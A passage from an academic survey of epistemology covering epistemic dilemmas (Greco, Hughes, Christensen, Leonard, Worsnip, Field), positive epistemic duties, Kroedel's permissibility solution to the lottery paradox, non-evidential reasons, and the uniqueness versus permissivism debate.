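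Daniel Greco approaches the question through blame. His argument comes from a chapter written for Hughes's *Essays on Epistemic Dilemmas* (2026), a collection that Oxford University Press scheduled for July 2026. As Hughes reports it, Greco suggests that what marks a moral dilemma is that a person will deserve blame, or have reason to feel guilty or apologise, whatever she does. Ordinary guilt seems out of place for most mistaken beliefs, so Greco proposes that epistemic blame consists in ceasing to trust someone as a source of information. He then argues that such blame can't be unavoidable:

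1. Your present beliefs should reflect your best estimate of what you will believe later.
2. Suppose you now believe that vitamin C prevents colds because Dylan told you so, but you know that she will face an epistemic dilemma tomorrow.
3. Whatever she does tomorrow, you will stop trusting her, and you will no longer have enough evidence for your belief about vitamin C.
4. You know this today but still believe her, which violates the first principle.

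Hughes makes three objections. First, if you know that Dylan is about to watch a conspiracy theorist's programme and will believe all of it, you can stop trusting her today. Second, the argument would rule out every epistemic norm. Suppose that Dylan will violate the norm of believing what the evidence supports, and that you will stop trusting her when she does. The same reasoning would imply that there is no such norm. Third, epistemic norms apply to creatures that we could never trust as sources, such as octopuses, which need to know about their surroundings. The first objection is enough to defeat the argument, and the third depends on the more controversial claim that animals are subject to norms of rationality.

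Hughes also argues that distrust can be unavoidable. In the example, Jamie has such an inflated opinion of his attractiveness that women's neutral expressions look flirtatious to him, and he doesn't realise that his perception is distorted. If he believes what he seems to see, we can't trust him about who is attracted to him. If he ignores it for no reason, he probably ignores accurate perceptions too, so we still can't trust him. This is a dilemma by Greco's standard. But we may distrust Jamie more because of his distorted perception than because of how he responds to it, and in that case our distrust doesn't show that he is subject to conflicting requirements.

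Hughes agrees with Greco that a false belief about the mug wouldn't make us stop trusting you, since anyone sensible would have made the same mistake. So if unavoidable distrust were the mark of a dilemma, Hughes's main example wouldn't count as one. He has to rely instead on his argument that rationality makes sense only if there is also a norm of knowledge.

### Alternatives to accepting a dilemma

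Smithies's four claims are that (1) evidence sometimes supports only incoherent beliefs, (2) rationality always requires beliefs that the evidence supports, (3) rationality always requires coherence, and (4) the requirements of rationality are never inconsistent. A dilemmist rejects (4). Smithies and Simion reject or restrict (1), for different reasons. Christensen, Nick Leonard, Worsnip and Field keep (1) and change (2), (3) or both.

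| Reply | What it changes | What it implies for Mabel |
|---|---|---|
| Accept dilemmas | (4) is false | She violates a requirement whatever she does |
| Weigh the ideals (Christensen) | (2) and (3) have exceptions | She should find the best balance |
| Indeterminacy (Leonard) | (2) and (3) are not definitely true | There is no definite answer |
| Two senses of "ought" (Worsnip) | (2) and (3) are not true in the same sense | Each sense gives a different answer |
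| Require incoherence (Field) | (3) is false | She should suspend judgement about the vicar and believe that her evidence supports his guilt |

In 2007, Christensen treated coherence and respect for evidence as ideals to balance against each other. The best argument for this is that it gives sensible advice. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between caring for his mother and leaving to fight the Nazi occupation of France. It seems natural to say that he should do whichever he has stronger reasons to do, and absurd that he should do both. Likewise, the logician who may have taken a drug should become less confident of his theorem, because respecting the evidence about his abilities matters more here than obeying the laws of probability.

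Smithies objects that we can't weigh coherence against evidence unless coherence gives us reasons for belief. In that case, not all reasons for belief come from evidence, and evidentialism is false. This is a serious problem for an evidentialist who wants to use the reply, but Christensen could accept that evidence isn't the only thing that matters.

Christensen's *Embracing Epistemic Dilemmas* (2021) discusses people whose higher-order evidence gives them reason to doubt their own reliability. He argues that separating norms into two kinds and appealing to indeterminacy both have drawbacks as ways of avoiding dilemmas. He can still accept weighing, because a person can choose the least irrational option and still violate a requirement. On this reading, Christensen keeps weighing but also gives up (4). Knoks can keep (4), because in his model a person who lets one ideal give way to the others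 has still done everything she ought to do.

*The Unity of Evidence and Coherence* presents Leonard's view that you definitely ought to have a belief only if every largest consistent combination of the requirements calls for it. When evidence and coherence conflict, some of these combinations keep one requirement and some keep the other, so it is indeterminate what you ought to believe. It is definitely false, however, that you ought to satisfy both requirements. The view is attractive because it avoids both a contradiction and an arbitrary ranking of the requirements.

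Smithies objects that the pilot's case seems to have a clear answer, since relying on her fuel calculation would be reckless. But the danger of a crash affects what she should *do*, not what she should *believe*. The logician's case is a better test because nothing dangerous depends on his theorem. Many people would still say that he should definitely become less confident, and Leonard's view can't explain why.

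Worsnip's solution is that Mabel ought to respect her evidence in one sense of "ought" and ought to be coherent in another. This is no more contradictory than calling someone tall for a philosopher but not for a basketball player. The great advantage of this solution is that both requirements hold without exception and deontic logic needs no revision.

Hughes doubts that distinguishing senses of "ought" removes a conflict. Suppose Rule 1 of a game requires players to wear a hat on Mondays, and Rule 2 forbids wearing one on even-numbered days of the month. On Monday the 2nd, it doesn't help to say that a player ought to wear a hat in the Rule 1 sense of "ought" and ought not to in the Rule 2 sense. Worsnip could reply that the two rules belong to a single game, whereas evidence and coherence are as different as morality and self-interest. But Field argues that Worsnip still needs to establish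 this difference. You are epistemically irrational if you ignore your evidence, and the same seems true if your beliefs are incoherent. A conflict between two requirements isn't a reason to assign them to different domains.

Field thinks rationality sometimes requires incoherence between a person's attitudes and her beliefs about what she ought to believe. On this view, she should follow the true requirements of rationality and also believe what her evidence supports, even when that evidence misleads her about those requirements. This differs from dilemmism because she can do everything rationality requires. Accepting such incoherence also lets people study strange theories of rationality without reorganising their other beliefs. David Hume could wonder by day whether past experience is any guide to the future, then play billiards in the evening without worrying about what the balls would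 do.

Field also defends incoherence by its benefits, but these arguments are less convincing. In one example, Sanjay spends all night reading conspiracy theories and believes them. In the morning, he reads a BBC report that contradicts them, believes that too, and is puzzled. His puzzlement may lead him to investigate, whereas Billy, who dismisses the report to keep his beliefs coherent, will go on believing nonsense. But Sanjay's incoherence is useful because it gives him a reason to remove it. His beliefs also conflict about the world, not about what he ought to believe. And Field says only that such incoherence is sometimes permissible.

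In another example, a device that perfectly assesses evidence tells your great-granddaughter that her evidence supports *P* and also supports the claim that it doesn't support *P*. Field suggests that she could then know both *P* and that her evidence doesn't support *P*. But if "support" means the same thing throughout, she can't know the second claim. It is false, because the device is accurate and her evidence does support *P*.

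The pilot's case is the hardest for this view. If her evidence still supports believing that she has enough fuel, and also supports believing that she shouldn't be confident of it, she should believe both. Field admits that such combinations sound absurd and may be psychologically impossible, but replies that the norm of believing only what one knows is also hard to follow. But that norm is hard to follow because people can't always tell what they know, whereas the pilot can tell that she is incoherent. Her evidence of hypoxia is also a reason to think that her fuel calculation is wrong.

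## Moving from support to justification

Evidentialists hold that what a person's total evidence supports settles what she is justified in believing. This step from support to justification relies on several principles, each of which has a possible counterexample.

| Principle | Case that presses it |
|---|---|
| One may believe whatever one's evidence supports | Galileo's sentence |
| One ought to believe whatever one's evidence supports | The endless trivial claims that any evidence supports |
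| Whoever may hold each of several beliefs may hold them all | The lottery |
| Only evidence justifies | Discovering that one's own beliefs clash |
| A body of evidence justifies at most one attitude to a claim | A believer who would have been an atheist if she had grown up elsewhere |

### Permission to believe what the evidence supports

Galileo has conclusive evidence for "I do not believe this sentence", but he would lose that evidence if he believed the sentence. If support is enough for propositional justification, he has propositional justification to believe it. Yet he could never turn this into doxastic justification, because a justified belief must rest on evidence that the believer still has while holding the belief.

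Having grounds one doesn't use is not unusual. Alfred, who believes *q* for a bad reason, could reason his way to a well-founded belief. Someone who can't follow a long proof has grounds that a better logician could use. Galileo's reasoning has no such fault. A friend who knew everything Galileo knows could justifiably believe that Galileo doesn't believe the sentence, but Galileo couldn't justifiably believe this himself, however much his thinking improved.

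So either propositional justification can be permanently unusable, or it requires more than evidential support. On the first option, when we call Galileo propositionally justified, we say what his evidence supports, but not that he may believe it. Tal and Silva defend simple evidentialism by saying that he may form the belief and must then drop it, but this doesn't really give him permission either. Belief is a lasting state, and permission to be in a state seems to permit nothing if it ends as soon as one is in that state. Permission to perform an act can end once used and still permit something. For example, a library may let readers borrow a book only if they have none on loan. A reader loses this permission by using it, but by then she has borrowed the book.

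The best defence of the principle is to add a condition like Conee's, that the evidence must not indicate that believing the claim would destroy the claim's support. If the condition instead depended on what would actually happen, two people with the same evidence could differ in justification because of some hidden fact about their brains. Nearly all ordinary beliefs meet the condition. Believing that the light was red, for example, does not change what Anna said.

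### A duty to believe what the evidence supports

Feldman and Conee say that justified attitudes are also obligatory. Mark Nelson disagrees. *The Duty to Object* (2018) quotes his view that we have "negative epistemic duties, but no positive epistemic duties". He thinks we ought not to believe some things, but that evidence alone never obliges us to believe anything.

He argues that any evidence justifies infinitely many beliefs. A juror who has heard only Anna has good evidence that the light was red. She has equally good evidence that the light was red or the van was blue, that the light was red or the van was green, and so on. If support created duties, she would have infinitely many and could never fulfil them all.

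Feldman and Conee would not accept that the impossibility alone refutes them, because they think a standard can apply to people who can't meet it. They also need this answer to rebut an older argument, which *The Duty to Object* traces to William Alston and Alvin Plantinga, that nobody has duties about belief because nobody can believe at will. But the answer works only if failing to meet the standard is some kind of fault. The paranoid man's belief is defective, but a juror who never wonders whether the light was red or the van was blue has no defect.

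A better reply limits the duty to believe. Kiesewetter (2019), in *Can the lottery paradox be solved*, holds that a person ought to believe a claim if she has justification for it and pays enough attention to the question. Nobody attends to infinitely many questions, so Nelson's argument doesn't apply. Simion, in *Epistemic Oughts of Attention*, attributes a similar restriction to Stewart Cohen. But she herself holds that anyone with sufficient, undefeated evidence for a claim ought to believe it, whether or not she is attending to the question, so Simion needs another answer to Nelson.

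Kiesewetter supports the duty with an example of two climate scientists who work with organisations that deny climate change. Both have very strong evidence that it is happening and are thinking about the question. One believes that it isn't happening, and the other suspends judgement. The second scientist seems open to criticism too, which is hard to explain if evidence only ever permits belief. Nelson can accept this criticism, however, because he denies only that people ought to believe things on the evidence alone, without "some further interest, desire, duty, or such like". The dispute is then about whether attending to a question is a practical matter. Kiesewetter counts it as part of a person's epistemic circumstances, which seems right, since a person can consider a question without caring about the answer.

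Others weaken the duty instead. Stapleford (2013), in *Imperfect epistemic duties and the justificational fecundity of evidence*, doubts that we ever have a duty to add any particular belief, but thinks we can still have positive duties of the kind Kant called imperfect, such as the duty to help others, which doesn't specify whom to help on each occasion. McGrath (2025), in *We have positive epistemic duties*, defends simple, compound and disjunctive duties to believe, and argues that people can have them without fully appreciating how strong their evidence is. This doesn't commit him to Feldman and Conee's equation, and his *Evidentialism and Having Evidence* defends evidentialism but denies that justification is equivalent to obligation.

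Sometimes a person who is considering a question may be permitted, but not required, to believe what their evidence supports. Shoaibi (2023), in *Reductive Evidentialism and the Normativity of Logic*, discusses an example in which you want to deposit a cheque and find a long queue at the bank. You remember that the bank was open on a Saturday a couple of weeks ago, but you know that banks sometimes change their hours, and a wasted trip would be only a mild nuisance. Jonathan Way thinks you are permitted either to believe that the bank will be open this Saturday or to suspend judgement. If he is right, considering a question with sufficient evidence doesn't always create a duty to believe. One could still say that the duty requires stronger support than the permission does, which would fit both the bank example and the climate scientist.

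None of this removes the harder conflicts. Mabel is considering both whether the vicar did it and what the clues support. If her evidence strongly supports each of her conflicting attitudes, she still has both duties, even if the duty is limited to questions she is considering.

### From each belief to all of them

If justification is only permission, the lottery paradox may have a simple solution. Kroedel, in *The Permissibility Solution to the Lottery Paradox*, points out that "for each ticket, she may believe that it will lose" can mean two things. Let B₁ be "she believes that ticket 1 will lose", and so on up to Bₙ:

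- **Separate permissions:** she may B₁, and she may B₂, … and she may Bₙ.
- **One joint permission:** she may (B₁ and B₂ and … and Bₙ).

Being permitted to hold each of several beliefs doesn't imply being permitted to hold them all together, just as you may be free to eat any piece of a cake without being free to eat the whole cake. Kroedel thinks you may believe of any one ticket that it will lose, since it very probably will, but you may not believe this of all the tickets together. He can then keep a limited form of conjunction closure, on which anyone who may hold several beliefs *together* may believe their conjunction. He rejects the usual form, which requires only that each belief be justified separately, while Kyburg rejects both forms.

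| May the ticket-holder… | Kyburg | Kroedel |
|---|---|---|
| believe that ticket 1 will lose? | Yes | Yes |
| believe of every ticket, all at once, that it will lose? | Yes | No |
| believe that all the tickets will lose? | No | No |

Littlejohn's *Lotteries, Probabilities, and Permissions* (2012) objects that this gives people too many permissions. Suppose the ticket-holder forms her beliefs one at a time until she has as many as she may hold together. The next ticket is as likely to lose as the others. If she may not believe that it will lose, high probability isn't enough for permission.

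Kroedel answers that she may still hold the new belief, but not together with the earlier ones. The conclusion that she ought not to hold it at all requires factual detachment, the principle that if it ought to be that *Y* if *X*, and *X* is true, then it ought to be that *Y*. That principle fails in other cases. Perhaps it ought to be that if a man believes he ought to do something, he does it. It doesn't follow that a man who irrationally believes he ought to burn down his neighbour's shed ought to do so. So when a person believes of every ticket that it will lose, each belief is permissible, but holding all of them is not. Kroedel admits that this may seem odd, but the same is true of someone who eats the whole cake.

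Littlejohn's *Don't Know, Don't Believe* (2013) turns the objection into a demand for an explanation. If probability permits someone to believe that the first ticket will lose, why must she stop forming such beliefs about other tickets, when each is equally likely to lose? Each added belief raises the risk that her set of beliefs contains an error. But a rule against making that risk too high would be wrong, because it would stop thoughtful people from believing that at least one of their beliefs is false. Littlejohn thinks they plainly should believe this, and even know it.

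Kroedel, in *Why Epistemic Permissions Don't Agglomerate*, derives the limit without that rule:

1. Two claims, *q* and *r*, are each probable enough to believe, so she may believe *q* and she may believe *r*.
2. The conjunction "*q* and *r*" is too improbable to believe.
3. If she might hold both beliefs together, she might also believe the conjunction.
4. So she may not hold both together.

The same reasoning applies to longer lists. If "too improbable" means less likely than not, she is not permitted to believe of each of 501 tickets out of 1,000 that it will lose, because the probability that all 501 will lose is 0.499.

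The derivation is valid, but it isn't specific to lotteries, and it gives a bad result in the preface case. Each of the historian's 300 claims has a probability of 0.99, so she may believe any one of them. But the probability that 69 of them are all true is just under one half. By the same standard, she may hold at most 68 of these beliefs together and must give up the other 232, although she checked them all equally well. Kroedel can't let her keep all 300 unless he also lets her believe that her book has no mistakes, which is very improbable. He could say, as with the cake, that each belief remains permissible and only holding all of them is not. That sounds right for someone who believes every ticket will lose, but it is much harder to accept that a careful historian does something wrong by believing what she wrote. Kyburg's view handles her case better because it lets her keep every belief.

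Littlejohn also doubts that anyone may believe even one ticket will lose. In his example, Coop believes that his friends' tickets will lose, so he is ready to say that he doesn't know where the winning ticket is, but that it is among the others. Littlejohn thinks it would be deeply irrational to *believe* this, not merely odd to say it, because someone who knows he isn't in a position to know something shouldn't take a stand on it. Kroedel replies that the link between high probability and permission to believe is at least as plausible as that principle, so one can reject the principle instead. In his earlier paper, Kroedel suggests that knowledge may be required for assertion but not for belief, which would explain why Coop's remark sounds strange.

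Kiesewetter raises a different problem by connecting the permission view with the duty to believe. Suppose a buyer can choose any ticket and carefully considers whether each one will lose. If she ought to believe well-supported claims that she attends to, she ought to believe of each ticket that it will lose. By agglomeration, she ought to hold all these beliefs together. Since she may believe whatever she ought to believe, she may hold them all together, and the paradox returns. Hughes would reject agglomeration, but Kiesewetter takes defenders of the permission view to accept it.

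They could deny that anyone ever ought to believe something less than certain, but then the climate scientist who suspends judgement does nothing wrong. They could also limit the duty to believe to claims that a person may conjoin with anything else she is justified in believing. That excludes the lottery beliefs, along with every other uncertain belief. With a threshold of 0.9, a claim with a probability of 0.99 fails the test once she is justified in believing some independent claim with a probability of 0.901, because their conjunction has a probability of only 0.892.

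Sometimes a person may hold either of two beliefs but not both. In Kiesewetter's example, George has good evidence for *p* but can't be bothered to form a view. He also has good evidence that he doesn't believe *p*. If he came to believe *p*, he would lose his evidence that he doesn't believe it, so he may not combine the two beliefs. But believing that ticket 1 will lose doesn't affect the evidence about ticket 2. Kiesewetter therefore proposes that permissions to hold individual beliefs combine into permission to hold them all, unless adopting one belief would undermine the justification for another. This proposal blocks Kroedel's solution, but anyone who accepts it and also thinks we may believe of each ticket that it will lose has to follow Kyburg and give up even the limited form of conjunction closure.

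Higher-order evidence may provide a further exception. Perhaps the pilot is permitted to believe that she has enough fuel, and permitted to believe that she isn't competent to judge, but not permitted to believe both. Littlejohn suspects that, in cases like this, the evidence of incompetence removes her permission to believe that she has enough fuel.

### Reasons that evidence does not provide

Evidentialists hold that only evidence bears on justification. In *Facts about incoherence as non-evidential epistemic reasons*, Eva Schmidt (2023) argues against the closely related principle that all epistemic reasons for an attitude to a claim come from evidence about that claim. The principle is attractive because epistemic reasons are supposed to be connected to truth, and evidence indicates what is true.

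Schmidt's counterexamples involve people with incoherent attitudes. In one, someone plays a lottery by choosing six numbers from 1 to 49, and in another, Miss Marple and Hercule Poirot disagree. Schmidt argues that this incoherence gives a person a reason to reassess their evidence, and so to suspend judgement on all the claims involved. Suspending judgement lets them revise their views and usually end up with attitudes that are both coherent and well supported.

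Suppose the juror believes that the van left its depot at nine, that the drive to the junction takes at least twenty minutes, and that the accident happened at ten past nine. She then notices that these can't all be true. It seems she shouldn't rely on any of them until she has checked. Yet the clash between her *beliefs* doesn't look like evidence about when the van left.

An evidentialist can reply that higher-order evidence counts too. Schmidt grants that this reply works in other cases. For example, if conclusive evidence is coming, that is a reason to wait, and it also indicates that the present evidence doesn't settle the question. Likewise, signs of hypoxia indicate that a pilot may have failed to settle whether she has enough fuel. The juror's incoherence could be similar, because it indicates that she has misjudged some of her evidence.

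Schmidt thinks that incoherence is a problem even for evidentialists who count higher-order evidence. They can reply that incoherence looks like higher-order evidence when it indicates a mistake in judging the evidence, and that it is less clear otherwise that the person has any reason to suspend judgement. The historian knows that her beliefs can't all be true, but on the threshold view she has judged her evidence perfectly, and few people would tell her to suspend judgement on all 300 claims. Schmidt could answer that the juror's reason to suspend judgement comes from good intellectual conduct, whatever the incoherence indicates, and she ultimately explains epistemic reasons in terms of such conduct. An evidentialist may accept that the juror has a reason to *recheck* the evidence, but treat this as a reason for action rather than for any attitude to the three claims.

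Silva and Bernecker's distinction between evidence for a claim and reasons to believe it applies to more than self-defeating and self-fulfilling beliefs. A lottery ticket-holder has strong evidence that her ticket will lose, but if belief aims at knowledge and she knows that she can't know it will lose, she has no reason to believe it will. Someone who denies that belief aims at knowledge can reject this example, but Galileo's case depends only on the weaker assumption that belief aims at truth.

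Silva and Bernecker describe a similar gap in a case of misleading testimony. Job sees a barn in a field and concludes that there is a farm building there. Later a reliable person mistakenly tells him that the area is full of fake barns. Job did see a barn and still remembers it, so on their view of evidence, "there is a barn in the field" can remain part of his evidence. It guarantees that his conclusion is true, yet he shouldn't go on believing that conclusion. They conclude that a person can have conclusive evidence for a claim without sufficient reason to believe it.

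*In Defense of Conditional Uniqueness* (Demircioğlu, 2021) compares undercutting evidence to the packing material around a fragile glass. The packing stops the glass from breaking without making it any less fragile, and undercutting evidence may similarly mask support without removing it.

If justification follows reasons to believe, these examples count against evidentialism as Feldman and Conee state it, because Job's total evidence still entails a claim that he isn't justified in believing. An evidentialist can answer Job's case more easily than Galileo's. She can say that once Job hears the testimony, he no longer has the barn itself as evidence, only the fact that he seemed to see one. That fact and the testimony together don't support his conclusion well enough. She can't give this reply in Galileo's case, because his evidence is beyond doubt until he forms the belief.

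### One body of evidence, one attitude at most

Evidence that permits either of two opposite beliefs creates no dilemma, unlike evidence that requires both. The uniqueness thesis rules out both situations by holding that a body of evidence makes at most one attitude to a given claim rational. Permissivists think some evidence makes more than one attitude to the same claim rational. Even if true, uniqueness doesn't guarantee that attitudes to different claims will cohere, so it can't resolve Mabel's conflict.

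Shoaibi quotes an example from Miriam Schoenfield that favours permissivism. In it, you grew up in a religious community, have thought for a long time about the arguments for God's existence, and find them convincing. You then learn that if you had grown up elsewhere, you would have rejected those arguments and become an atheist on the same evidence. Schoenfield thinks that both responses can be rational.

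Roger White argued in 2014 that they can't. Demircioğlu sets out the argument as follows:

1. Necessarily, it is rational to believe a claim if and only if one's total evidence supports it.
2. If a body of evidence supports a claim, it does so necessarily.
3. No body of evidence can support both a claim and its negation.
4. So if someone with certain total evidence rationally believes a claim, nobody with the same total evidence could rationally believe its negation.

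This does not rule out Way's bank example, where the choice is between believing and suspending. To rule that out too, Demircioğlu adds Feldman and Conee's condition that suspending is rational only when the evidence supports neither side.

Permissivists usually answer that evidence supports a claim only relative to something else, such as a person's prior probabilities or her standards for weighing evidence. Suppose two jurors hear Anna and Ben, whose reports cancel out. One juror started with a credence of 0.7 that the light was red and the other with 0.3, although neither knew anything about this light. With a threshold of 0.6, the first may now believe that it was red and the second that it was not. White's conclusion then applies only to people who share priors. But it is fair to ask what entitled either juror to her starting point, since she had no evidence for it. Brueckner and Bundy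 (2012), in *On "epistemic permissiveness"*, reconstruct White's earlier arguments against permissivism and conclude that they fail too.

Demircioğlu accepts that the appeal to priors or standards blocks White's argument, and instead defends the claim that if evidence alone determines what is rational, then uniqueness is true. This conditional isn't obvious, because a body of evidence could by itself make two attitudes rational. White defends his third premise by arguing that if it were false, it would be rational to believe both a claim and its negation. A permissivist can reject that inference using Kroedel's point that permission to hold each belief isn't permission to hold both.

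Demircioğlu therefore uses a weaker premise. Evidence that supported both a claim and its negation would defeat itself, as Anna's and Ben's reports do when taken together, and so would justify neither belief. This works well if "supports" means "favours". It is less convincing against someone who thinks the evidence merely leaves each belief open, because it isn't clear why one open option would defeat another.

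The outcome matters to the evidentialists Shoaibi discusses, who hold that incoherence is never a separate fault. On their view, a person who believes both *P* and not-*P* is irrational only because no evidence is sufficient for both, so at least one of her beliefs lacks support. If they accept Schoenfield's verdict, they have to say instead that the evidence can't be sufficient for both *relative to a single set of standards*. But people can change their standards without being irrational. Derek Black, whose father groomed him to become a neo-Nazi leader, abandoned that ideology after fellow students challenged him and he began going to Shabbat dinners. Shoaibi thinks the main change was in whom he trusted.

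If a person may switch between sets of standards, these evidentialists must explain why she may not use one set to believe *P* and another to believe not-*P* at the same time. A rule against mixing standards would forbid this, but it looks like a coherence requirement, which they hoped to explain away. They can avoid the problem by accepting uniqueness, but then they must say that the believer or the atheist in Schoenfield's example has misjudged the evidence.
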